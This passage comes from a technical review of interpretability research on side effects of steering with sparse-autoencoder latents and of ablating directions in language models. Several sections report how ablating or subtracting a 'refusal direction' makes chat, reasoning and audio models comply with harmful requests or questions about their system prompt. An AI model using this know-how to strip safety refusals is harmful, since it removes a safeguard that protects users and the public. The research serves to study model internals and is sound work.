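where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the listed token that the model ranks highest, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

In a sample of 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents in early layers mostly had high input scores and those in late layers mostly had high output scores. Few latents scored highly on both. A layer 8 latent that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had little visible effect on the topic, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a layer 22 latent for "hair", which had an output score of 0.81, produced coherent text about hair.

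Steering a latent that detects a word may therefore produce a seemingly unrelated word, because the model continues as if the detected word were already in the text. Even some latents that scored well on both measures behaved this way. Steering one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, which can be explained without any overlap between a feature for contacts and a feature for lenses.

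Detecting latents also need stronger steering to have any effect. If one latent needs three times the steering strength of another for the same change in behaviour, its crosstalk will be about three times as large even if its overlaps are no larger. Better selection could therefore reduce side effects by allowing weaker steering, but Arad and colleagues scored only the intended concept, fluency and instruction-following.

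Jørgensen and Hansen changed both how they labelled the latents and how they chose them. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question by topic. They treated each latent in two layers of Gemma 2 9B as a detector, compared it with the tags, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a low threshold on the output score. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, the steering scores came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but were still below prompting.

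Part of this improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored better with the new labels, which were simple topics such as "baseball". But easier concepts can't be the whole explanation, because steering also mostly closed its gap with prompting in how well the answers included the concept. The method didn't work well in Llama 3.1 8B.

Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with the finding that detecting latents steer badly, but the two papers define detection differently. The input score is based on individual tokens, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's method favours latents that are active through much of a post on a topic. Such latents may be more likely to influence what the model writes about.

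Jørgensen and Hansen didn't measure effects on other concepts either, and their examples suggest the omission matters. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an "alcohol" latent answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2 on the benchmark. The researchers call steering a form of controlled damage and think it makes models less useful in production.

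### Interpretable latents are not always useful ones

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more understandable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering performance with the method from *AxBench*.

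The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. If we ignore ties, this means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the densest.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. The table compares this method with selection by output score and with no selection. The two papers used different SAEs and concepts, so scores are comparable only within a row.

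| Study and model | No selection | Output score | Change in top token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.293 | 0.546 | – |
| Arad and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.387 | 0.470 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

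Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they measure it against the lower baseline published with *AxBench*. Compared with their own unfiltered latents, the gain was 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Wang and colleagues' gains may also be somewhat inflated, because they tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

Among latents selected for their strong effect on the output, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. A good description is therefore little help in finding which of these latents steer well.

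The new selection method could make side effects worse. It favours latents that change the model's next-token prediction a lot, whether or not the change relates to the intended concept, so a latent that disturbs many features at once could rank highly. The steering score would exclude latents that make the text incoherent, but not those that also shift the model's tone or opinions.

Goyal and Daumé write that evaluations of whether steering changes only the intended property "remain limited". This is true of the work on feature selection, except for Duan's screening of latents, which measured collateral changes directly. Another way to select a latent is to look at what it connects to. Shi and colleagues report a preliminary experiment from the *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 in which a language model had to pick the latent that would steer a prompt from similar-looking candidates. On a scale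 where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each latent, and 0.381 when it also saw the later latents each one feeds into. The better score is still closer to chance than to perfect, so the risk of choosing the wrong latent remains considerable.

### Separate latents that still move other concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured side effects using a grammar they wrote to generate about 383,000 English sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They trained SAEs on the activations that these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

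By the usual measures, the SAEs separated the concepts well. Most latents responded to at most one concept, and a probe could recover all four concepts from the full set of latents. The main weakness was that the SAEs split single concepts across many latents. A probe for one concept typically kept improving noticeably until it used at least ten latents.

The researchers then steered one latent for each concept value. They chose latents by their estimated effect on a probe in the model's final layer, so the results don't come from picking latents that only detect a concept. They set each latent to five times its maximum value and used probes in the final layer to measure all four concepts. Their selectivity score for a latent that targets the value $z_i$ is

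$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta \log p(z_i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta \log p(z_j)|},$$

where the sum covers all the values of the other three concepts. The table gives the average selectivity for SAEs trained with a weak correlation (0.1) or a strong one (0.9) between two concept values.

| SAE type | Pythia-70M, weak | Pythia-70M, strong | Gemma 2 2B, weak | Gemma 2 2B, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
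| Top-K | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The sum includes seven to nine other values, so steering that moved everything equally would score 0.11 to 0.14. A typical score of 0.25 means the other values moved about half as much as the target on average. That is a large side effect for latents that had seemed to represent one concept each. A few latents scored much better, around 1.

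Only one of the six averages was lower with the strong correlation, falling from 0.30 to 0.25 for the sparse shift SAEs in Gemma 2 2B. This counts against the idea that the SAEs had merged concepts because they occurred together. But the test is fairly weak, because the researchers correlated only one pair of values at a time and the table averages over all of them.

Latents may also become mixed because many phrases in the grammar are specific to a combination of domain and sentiment. For example, "the evil sorcerer" is always both fantasy and negative, so a latent that responds to this phrase would carry both concepts even if they were uncorrelated across the whole dataset. Using that latent to steer text towards fantasy would then make the text more negative, even without crosstalk.

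Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents together and found that the combined effect was nearly the sum of the separate effects, with the fit explaining at least 93% of the variance in every case. They conclude that the latents act on non-overlapping subspaces but still affect other concepts.

But additive effects don't show that two directions are perpendicular. For any linear reading $r_j$,

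$$r_j \cdot (\alpha d_1 + \beta d_2) = \alpha\,(r_j \cdot d_1) + \beta\,(r_j \cdot d_2),$$

whatever the angle between $d_1$ and $d_2$. Crosstalk below a threshold would be additive too. The result does suggest that the steered models were still responding in a fairly regular way, even at five times the normal maximum, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the side effects.

The sparse shift SAEs give some evidence about whether later layers cause the side effects. These SAEs learn from differences between pairs of activations, and they were trained on the final layer, where the probes are, instead of the middle layer. If their latents were also steered at the final layer, as the set-up implies, no later layer could have produced the side effects. The probes' scores would be linear in the activation there, which would also explain why the additive fit was perfect to two decimal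 places in every sparse shift SAE. Yet in three of the four settings, these latents were hardly more selective than the others. In at least those settings, the side effects probably came from the directions themselves, which could be mixtures of features or could overlap with the directions of other features in the model.

### Telling a mixed latent from overlapping features

An SAE is trained only on activations, and different features can produce the same activations. In the earlier example, the model has perpendicular features for "dog" and "poodle", and its activations are 0, $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$. A second model could have a feature for dogs other than poodles along $w_1$ and a feature for poodles along $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$. These two features never occur together, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If the poodle feature has a value of $\sqrt{2}$ when present, the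 second model has the same activations as the first, with the same frequencies.

The same SAE would therefore fit both models equally well. Its poodle latent is a mixture in the first model and exactly right in the second. More data wouldn't settle which is the case, and neither would a better reconstruction. (Neither model is in superposition, since both have two features in two dimensions, but the same ambiguity arises when there are more features than dimensions.)

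Any difference must come from how later layers use the activations. The table shows what would happen if each model read each feature along the direction used to write it, with latents scaled to length 1. "Dog" means the feature along $w_1$ in both models.

| Intervention | Perpendicular features, mixed latent | Overlapping features, accurate latent |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the poodle latent by 8 | Poodle +5.7, dog +5.7 | Poodle +8, dog +5.7 |
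| Steer the dog latent by 8 | Poodle 0, dog +8 | Poodle +5.7, dog +8 |
| Steer the poodle latent by 8 after removing its dog component | Poodle +5.7, dog 0 | Poodle +4, dog 0 |

Steering the dog latent distinguishes the two cases, because it moves the poodle feature only if the features overlap. The last row gives a second test, if the experimenter doesn't rescale the vector after removing the dog component. The side effect vanishes in both cases, but the intended effect stays the same only if the latent was mixed. If the features overlap, the intended effect falls by a fraction equal to the square of the overlap, which is half in this example.

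Both tests can fail if the read and write directions differ. The second model could read poodles along $w_2$ alone, with the strength adjusted to give the right value. Then, as in the first model, steering the dog latent would leave the poodle feature unchanged, and removing the dog component wouldn't weaken the intended effect. Ruling this out would require estimating the read directions from the weights of later layers or from how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Comparing against a random vector of the same length doesn't help either, because it controls for the size of the push but not for what the latent contains.

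A stronger design separates the features in the data. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together, but a researcher can write equal numbers of texts for all four combinations of views. The average difference between texts for and against abortion then no longer includes the typical difference in views on immigration. The researcher can compare the resulting vector with the SAE latent at strengths that produce the same intended effect. If the vector still changes immigration answers as much as the latent does, the latent's mixing of the two views isn't the cause. If the side effect mostly disappears, the mixing probably is the cause. Mueller and colleagues' sentences would suit this test because their labels are known and the combinations can be balanced. The test can't be used for dogs and poodles, because every poodle is a dog and so one of the four combinations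 doesn't exist.

For features like those, one can change the SAE while keeping the model fixed. Merging should become less common in wider dictionaries, while absorption tends to increase with width and sparsity. Overlap between the model's own features shouldn't depend on the dictionary. Retraining the same SAE from another random seed isn't enough, because the sparsity penalty would favour the same mixtures.

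The clearest test would use small models with known features. A researcher could train an SAE on a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues, then steer both the SAE's latents and the true feature directions by the same amount. Side effects that appear only with the latents would come from the SAE, while those that appear with the true directions would be crosstalk. This would measure how often standard SAEs produce side effects that could be mistaken for crosstalk under known conditions, but applying that rate to a language model would require assumptions about how often its features are nested or correlated.

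## Side effects of removing a direction or a feature

If crosstalk causes most side effects, ablation should usually have fewer than steering, because it removes only what a feature was already contributing. An influential ablation experiment seems to fit this prediction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that removing one direction from 13 chat models made them refuse far fewer harmful requests but barely changed their scores on most tests of general ability. Later experiments have found larger side effects, some of which don't depend on superposition.

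### General abilities after removing the refusal direction

The direction was the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage-point change in score after ablation for four of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Average change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
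| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 |

TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which all 13 models did worse. The large fall on GSM8K came from a single model, Qwen 7B, which also had the largest fall on MMLU.

Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, so Arditi and colleagues thought it understandable that removing refusal would change the answers. When they asked Llama 3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified model rejected the premise, while the ablated model offered reasons for a cover-up. Rejecting a false premise is much like refusing a request, so the lower score may be a direct effect of removing the refusal direction rather than a result of its overlap with a separate truthfulness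 feature.

The other side effects were small partly because of how the researchers chose the direction. They started with many candidates from different layers and token positions and discarded any whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The results therefore show that each model has a refusal direction that can be removed with fairly small side effects, but not that this is typical of ablation.

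### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that side effects depend heavily on which direction is removed. In the Qwen2.5 models, most of the candidate difference-of-means directions had large side effects. The researchers trained a direction to control refusal while leaving answers to harmless prompts unchanged. Removing it weakened refusal about as much as removing the difference-of-means direction did, but lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 3.1 points across seven models, compared with 5.6. Some of the original damage was therefore probably avoidable and came from other content in the difference-of-means vector.

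They also found families of refusal directions spanning up to five dimensions, which let them test whether ablating one direction affects another perpendicular to it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Perpendicular directions don't overlap, so ablating one can't change the other at the point of ablation, and the layers in between must have been involved.

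Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for directions that barely affected each other, even in later layers. They found several that still controlled refusal, and removing more of them at once weakened refusal further. This supports one explanation for why projecting a single refusal direction out of a steering vector left most of the side effect.

Different kinds of refusal also share a mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, but ablating a single direction built from a mixture of all 11 suppressed refusal broadly. Removing the direction for one kind of refusal could therefore weaken another because both directions contain the shared component, even without crosstalk between separate features.

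Ablation's small effect on general abilities may not extend to models that reason at length before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that ablation made all four such models it tested comply with harmful requests more often. But it concludes that refusal was less cleanly separable from general capabilities in these models than in ordinary chat models.

### Why zero is not a neutral value

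Marshall and colleagues, who pointed out that a component's normal value is often far from zero, saw how much damage this can cause in a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent language model. After they ablated its refusal direction, it produced strings of digits and word fragments. Their correction replaces the component with its average value on prompts where the behaviour is absent:

$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v + (\hat v \cdot \mu^-)\,\hat v ,$$

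where $\hat v$ is the ablated direction and $\mu^-$ is the average activation on those prompts. With this correction, the model wrote coherent text and still stopped refusing.

Suppose the component along $\hat v$ averages 24 on harmful prompts and 20 on harmless ones. Plain ablation sets both to zero, which moves a typical harmless activation by 20, five times the difference between the two averages. The corrected version moves a typical harmful activation by 4 and leaves a typical harmless one unchanged.

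Now suppose that every other feature is perpendicular to $\hat v$, and that together they give the rest of a harmless activation a length of 15. Plain ablation doesn't change their readings directly, but it can still disrupt the next layer in two ways:

- If the layer has learned to subtract the usual 20 from its reading along $\hat v$, it now gets −20, whereas even a harmful prompt would normally give only 4.
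- The activation's total length falls from 25 to 15. When the layer rescales it to a standard length, every other reading grows by two thirds. A feature that used to read 0.36 now reads 0.6 and would cross a threshold of 0.5.

Neither effect requires overlap, and both could happen in a model with more dimensions than features. Side effects of uncorrected directional ablation are therefore weak evidence of superposition.

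Plain ablation worked in many other models. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in RWKV than in Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues' filter would probably have excluded directions that caused this much damage, which may be one reason their 13 models remained coherent.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, give an example in which ablation improved a model's judgement of something other than the ablation's target. They asked language models to rate sentences for moral, grammatical and economic value. One set of 68 sentences described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, each with four levels of grammatical error. A second set kept the actions but mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. Morality was therefore almost unrelated to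 grammar or price, and human ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05.

Many models confused morality with grammar or price. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10 for grammar, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects. Its economic ratings correlated at 0.73 with human moral ratings, but at no more than 0.30 with the objects' actual prices. Moral ratings, by contrast, were close to human ones and hardly depended on grammar or price. The large closed models did not confuse morality with grammar, although some smaller ones confused morality with price.

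The correlation with grammar was still 0.40 in a set of sentences that were equally predictable to the model at every level of grammaticality. This suggests that the link is not just due to immoral and ungrammatical sentences both being unusual.

The researchers then intervened on a difference-of-means vector for morality. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the intervention made the grammatical ratings agree better with human ratings. At the best layer, it raised the correlation between economic ratings and price from 0.20 to 0.55. They found similar improvements in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change.

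New damage is an unlikely explanation, because it would rarely make ratings more accurate. The intervention seems to have reduced contamination that was already there, as ablation should if crosstalk from morality was distorting the other readings. But Cho and colleagues didn't use ordinary ablation. They subtracted the component twice,

$$h' = h - 2\,(\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v ,$$

which reverses its sign and keeps its size. They chose this "double ablation" because removing the component once didn't reliably affect moral ratings in their validation tests.

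Simple crosstalk doesn't predict an improvement from double ablation. Suppose a sentence has moral value $m$ and grammatical value $g$, represented along directions with overlap $c$. The reading for grammar is $g + cm$. Removing the morality direction once leaves $g(1-c^2)$, with no moral contamination. Removing it twice gives

$$g\,(1-2c^2) - c\,m ,$$

so the contamination comes back with the opposite sign. With $c = 0.5$ and equal, independent variation in $m$ and $g$, the correlation between the reading and true grammatical value starts at 0.89. It rises to 1 after single ablation and falls to 0.71 after double ablation.

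The results make more sense if the morality vector captures only part of what the model represents about morality. If half of the contamination comes through the vector, reversing that half cancels the other half. The moral ratings fit this explanation, because their correlation with human ratings only fell from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers, and reversing all of the moral information should have made it negative. The improvement in the other ratings is therefore good evidence that moral information was interfering with them, but it doesn't show that removing a single direction would cleanly separate them from moral information.

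Cho and colleagues doubt that superposition is responsible, because the confusion was no weaker in models with more parameters or a wider residual stream. This is only weak evidence, since larger models may also store more features, and the typical overlap hardly depends on the number of features once there are many. They suspect the confusion arises because ordinary language uses "good" for all three kinds of value. This could give the features overlapping directions even in a model with spare dimensions, and the result would still be crosstalk. Alternatively, later layers might use a general representation of good and bad whenever the model rates something.

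### Removing groups of latents

Latent ablation should be more precise than directional ablation, because it does nothing where the latent is inactive. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) used it in a method called SHIFT to correct a biased classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4%. The researchers found 67 latents that contributed to its decisions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero.

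| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

Removing latents worked much better than removing neurons, even though the researchers chose the neurons using the balanced data. After retraining on the original, biased data, the classifier was as accurate as one trained on balanced data, so the ablation had left information about profession largely intact.

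The classifier had learned to use gender because gender predicted the answer perfectly in the training data, so the original problem was not crosstalk. The improvement shows that the latents for gender and profession were separate enough that removing one group did not destroy the other.

Gender and profession may not have been hard to separate. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the experiment, starting from an accuracy of 59%. Removing latents at every available point in the model raised accuracy to 88%, and removing them only at the embedding, before any layer had processed the text, raised it to 86%. Activations at the embedding represent individual tokens, so removing latents there is close to hiding words such as "she" from the model. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require separating gender from profession in activations where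 the model had combined them. A single SAE of a newer design reached 90% using only the residual stream at layer 4, so separation also seems possible after several layers of processing.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) looked for side effects between two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B: refusing harmful requests and refusing questions about the model itself, such as its system prompt. They picked 250 latents for each kind and set each group to zero at layer 20.

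| Latents removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-request group | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference group | 95% | 35% |
| Random latents | Same as with none removed | Same as with none removed |

Removing each group mostly affected its own kind of refusal, although the directions separating the two kinds of prompt from ordinary ones had an overlap of 0.25. Each figure is based on only 10 to 20 prompts, so the drop to 95% could come from a single answer. Removing the self-reference group made the model switch from explicit refusals to evasive answers, but a judge found no significant increase in compliance.

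The separation was weaker at layer 31. On a scale from 0 to 5, removing the harmful-request group raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 and with questions about the model by 0.65. At layer 20, compliance with questions about the model rose by only 0.05. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that layer 31 represents the language of refusal more than the reason for it. If so, the two groups of latents would affect the same words, and the side effect could come from this shared function without crosstalk.

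### The same latent in different contexts

An ablation can be precise on average and still have unpredictable effects on individual prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures this with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. The researchers removed one latent at a time from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded the change $\Delta_i$ in the scores of all possible next tokens. The first test of consistency is the average cosine between these changes:

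$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k).$$

A value of $C$ near 1 means removing the latent pushes the output in the same direction every time. If $C$ is low, further tests check for other patterns, such as two opposite directions or a small set of directions.

The study covered three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents. Among the latents related to facts about cities, 10,632 were active in enough contexts to analyse. Of these, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction, about 19% had effects confined mainly to a few dimensions, and most of the rest showed no clear pattern. Among the pointer-like latents, 3 of 239 had effects in a consistent direction. This is less surprising, because a latent that helps to copy a word from the prompt should promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another.

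Removing a latent always changes the activation along the same decoder direction $d_k$, by an amount equal to the latent's value, so the crosstalk at that point has the same pattern each time and varies only in size. The variety in the outputs must come from what later layers do with the change. They may use the latent differently in each context, or the same crosstalk may push different features across their thresholds. The study doesn't separate these possibilities, but it shows that the overlaps at the point of ablation aren't enough to predict the effect on the output.

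Removing random latents also reduced accuracy. The researchers removed groups of 4 to 78 pointer-like latents and compared them with random groups that were about as active. In one case, removing nine pointer-like latents lowered accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random ones lowered it to 93.6% on average. Across all 12 comparisons, removing the random groups lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.9 percentage points. Part of that drop is due to the design, because the test included only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so accuracy could not rise.

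### Ablation and steering at matched strength

Arditi and colleagues compare the two interventions most directly. They ablated the refusal direction and, separately, steered against it by subtracting the difference-of-means vector from every activation at one layer. Both methods weakened refusal about equally. In Llama 3 8B, either one reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. But subtraction increased prediction loss on harmless text much more than ablation did, on average across the 13 models.

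| Text | After ablation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.004 | 0.160 |
| Answers from an instruction dataset | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| The model's own answers | 0.023 | 0.313 |

On the instruction dataset, however, four of the five Llama models had slightly lower loss after subtraction than after ablation. The comparison is also biased towards ablation, because the researchers chose each direction partly for having little effect on harmless prompts when ablated, but didn't apply a similar test to subtraction.

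Ablating the refusal direction and subtracting the difference-of-means vector have similar effects on refusal, but they move activations by different amounts. Suppose the component along the refusal direction averages 10 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones. Subtracting the vector lowers both averages by 9, to 1 and −8. Ablation sets both to zero, so it moves a typical harmless activation by 1 instead of 9. We'd expect subtraction to do more damage to harmless text whether the cause was crosstalk, later processing or the size of the change. The result confirms that ablation can do less damage in practice, but it isn't specific evidence for superposition.

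Random-direction controls for ablation have a similar problem. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) found that ablating the refusal direction changed a logarithmic measure of an audio model's tendency to refuse by 7.10, while ablating random directions changed it by at most 0.02. But in 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only 1/64 of the activation's length, so ablating it removes very little. A fairer control would remove a component as large as the refusal component, but along an unrelated direction.

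Directional ablation is itself steering with a strength of $-\hat v \cdot h$, so steering with exactly matched strength on every token would be the same intervention. A more useful test would ablate the direction on prompts where the feature is present, add it by the same amounts on prompts where the feature is absent, and measure the same unrelated features in both sets. For features that stay above their thresholds, crosstalk predicts shifts of equal size and opposite sign in the first layer that reads the activation.

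Khindkar and Povarova came fairly close to testing whether adding a feature disturbs unrelated features more than removing the same amount of it. Besides setting their latents to zero, they raised them on 50 harmless questions to their average values on the prompts the model normally refuses. Raising the harmful-request group caused 8 refusals and raising the self-reference group caused 7, compared with none in 150 trials with random latents. Both interventions kept the latents within a normal range of values, but the researchers measured the intended effects of each, and on different prompts. Their results therefore don't settle the question, and neither do the other experiments here.
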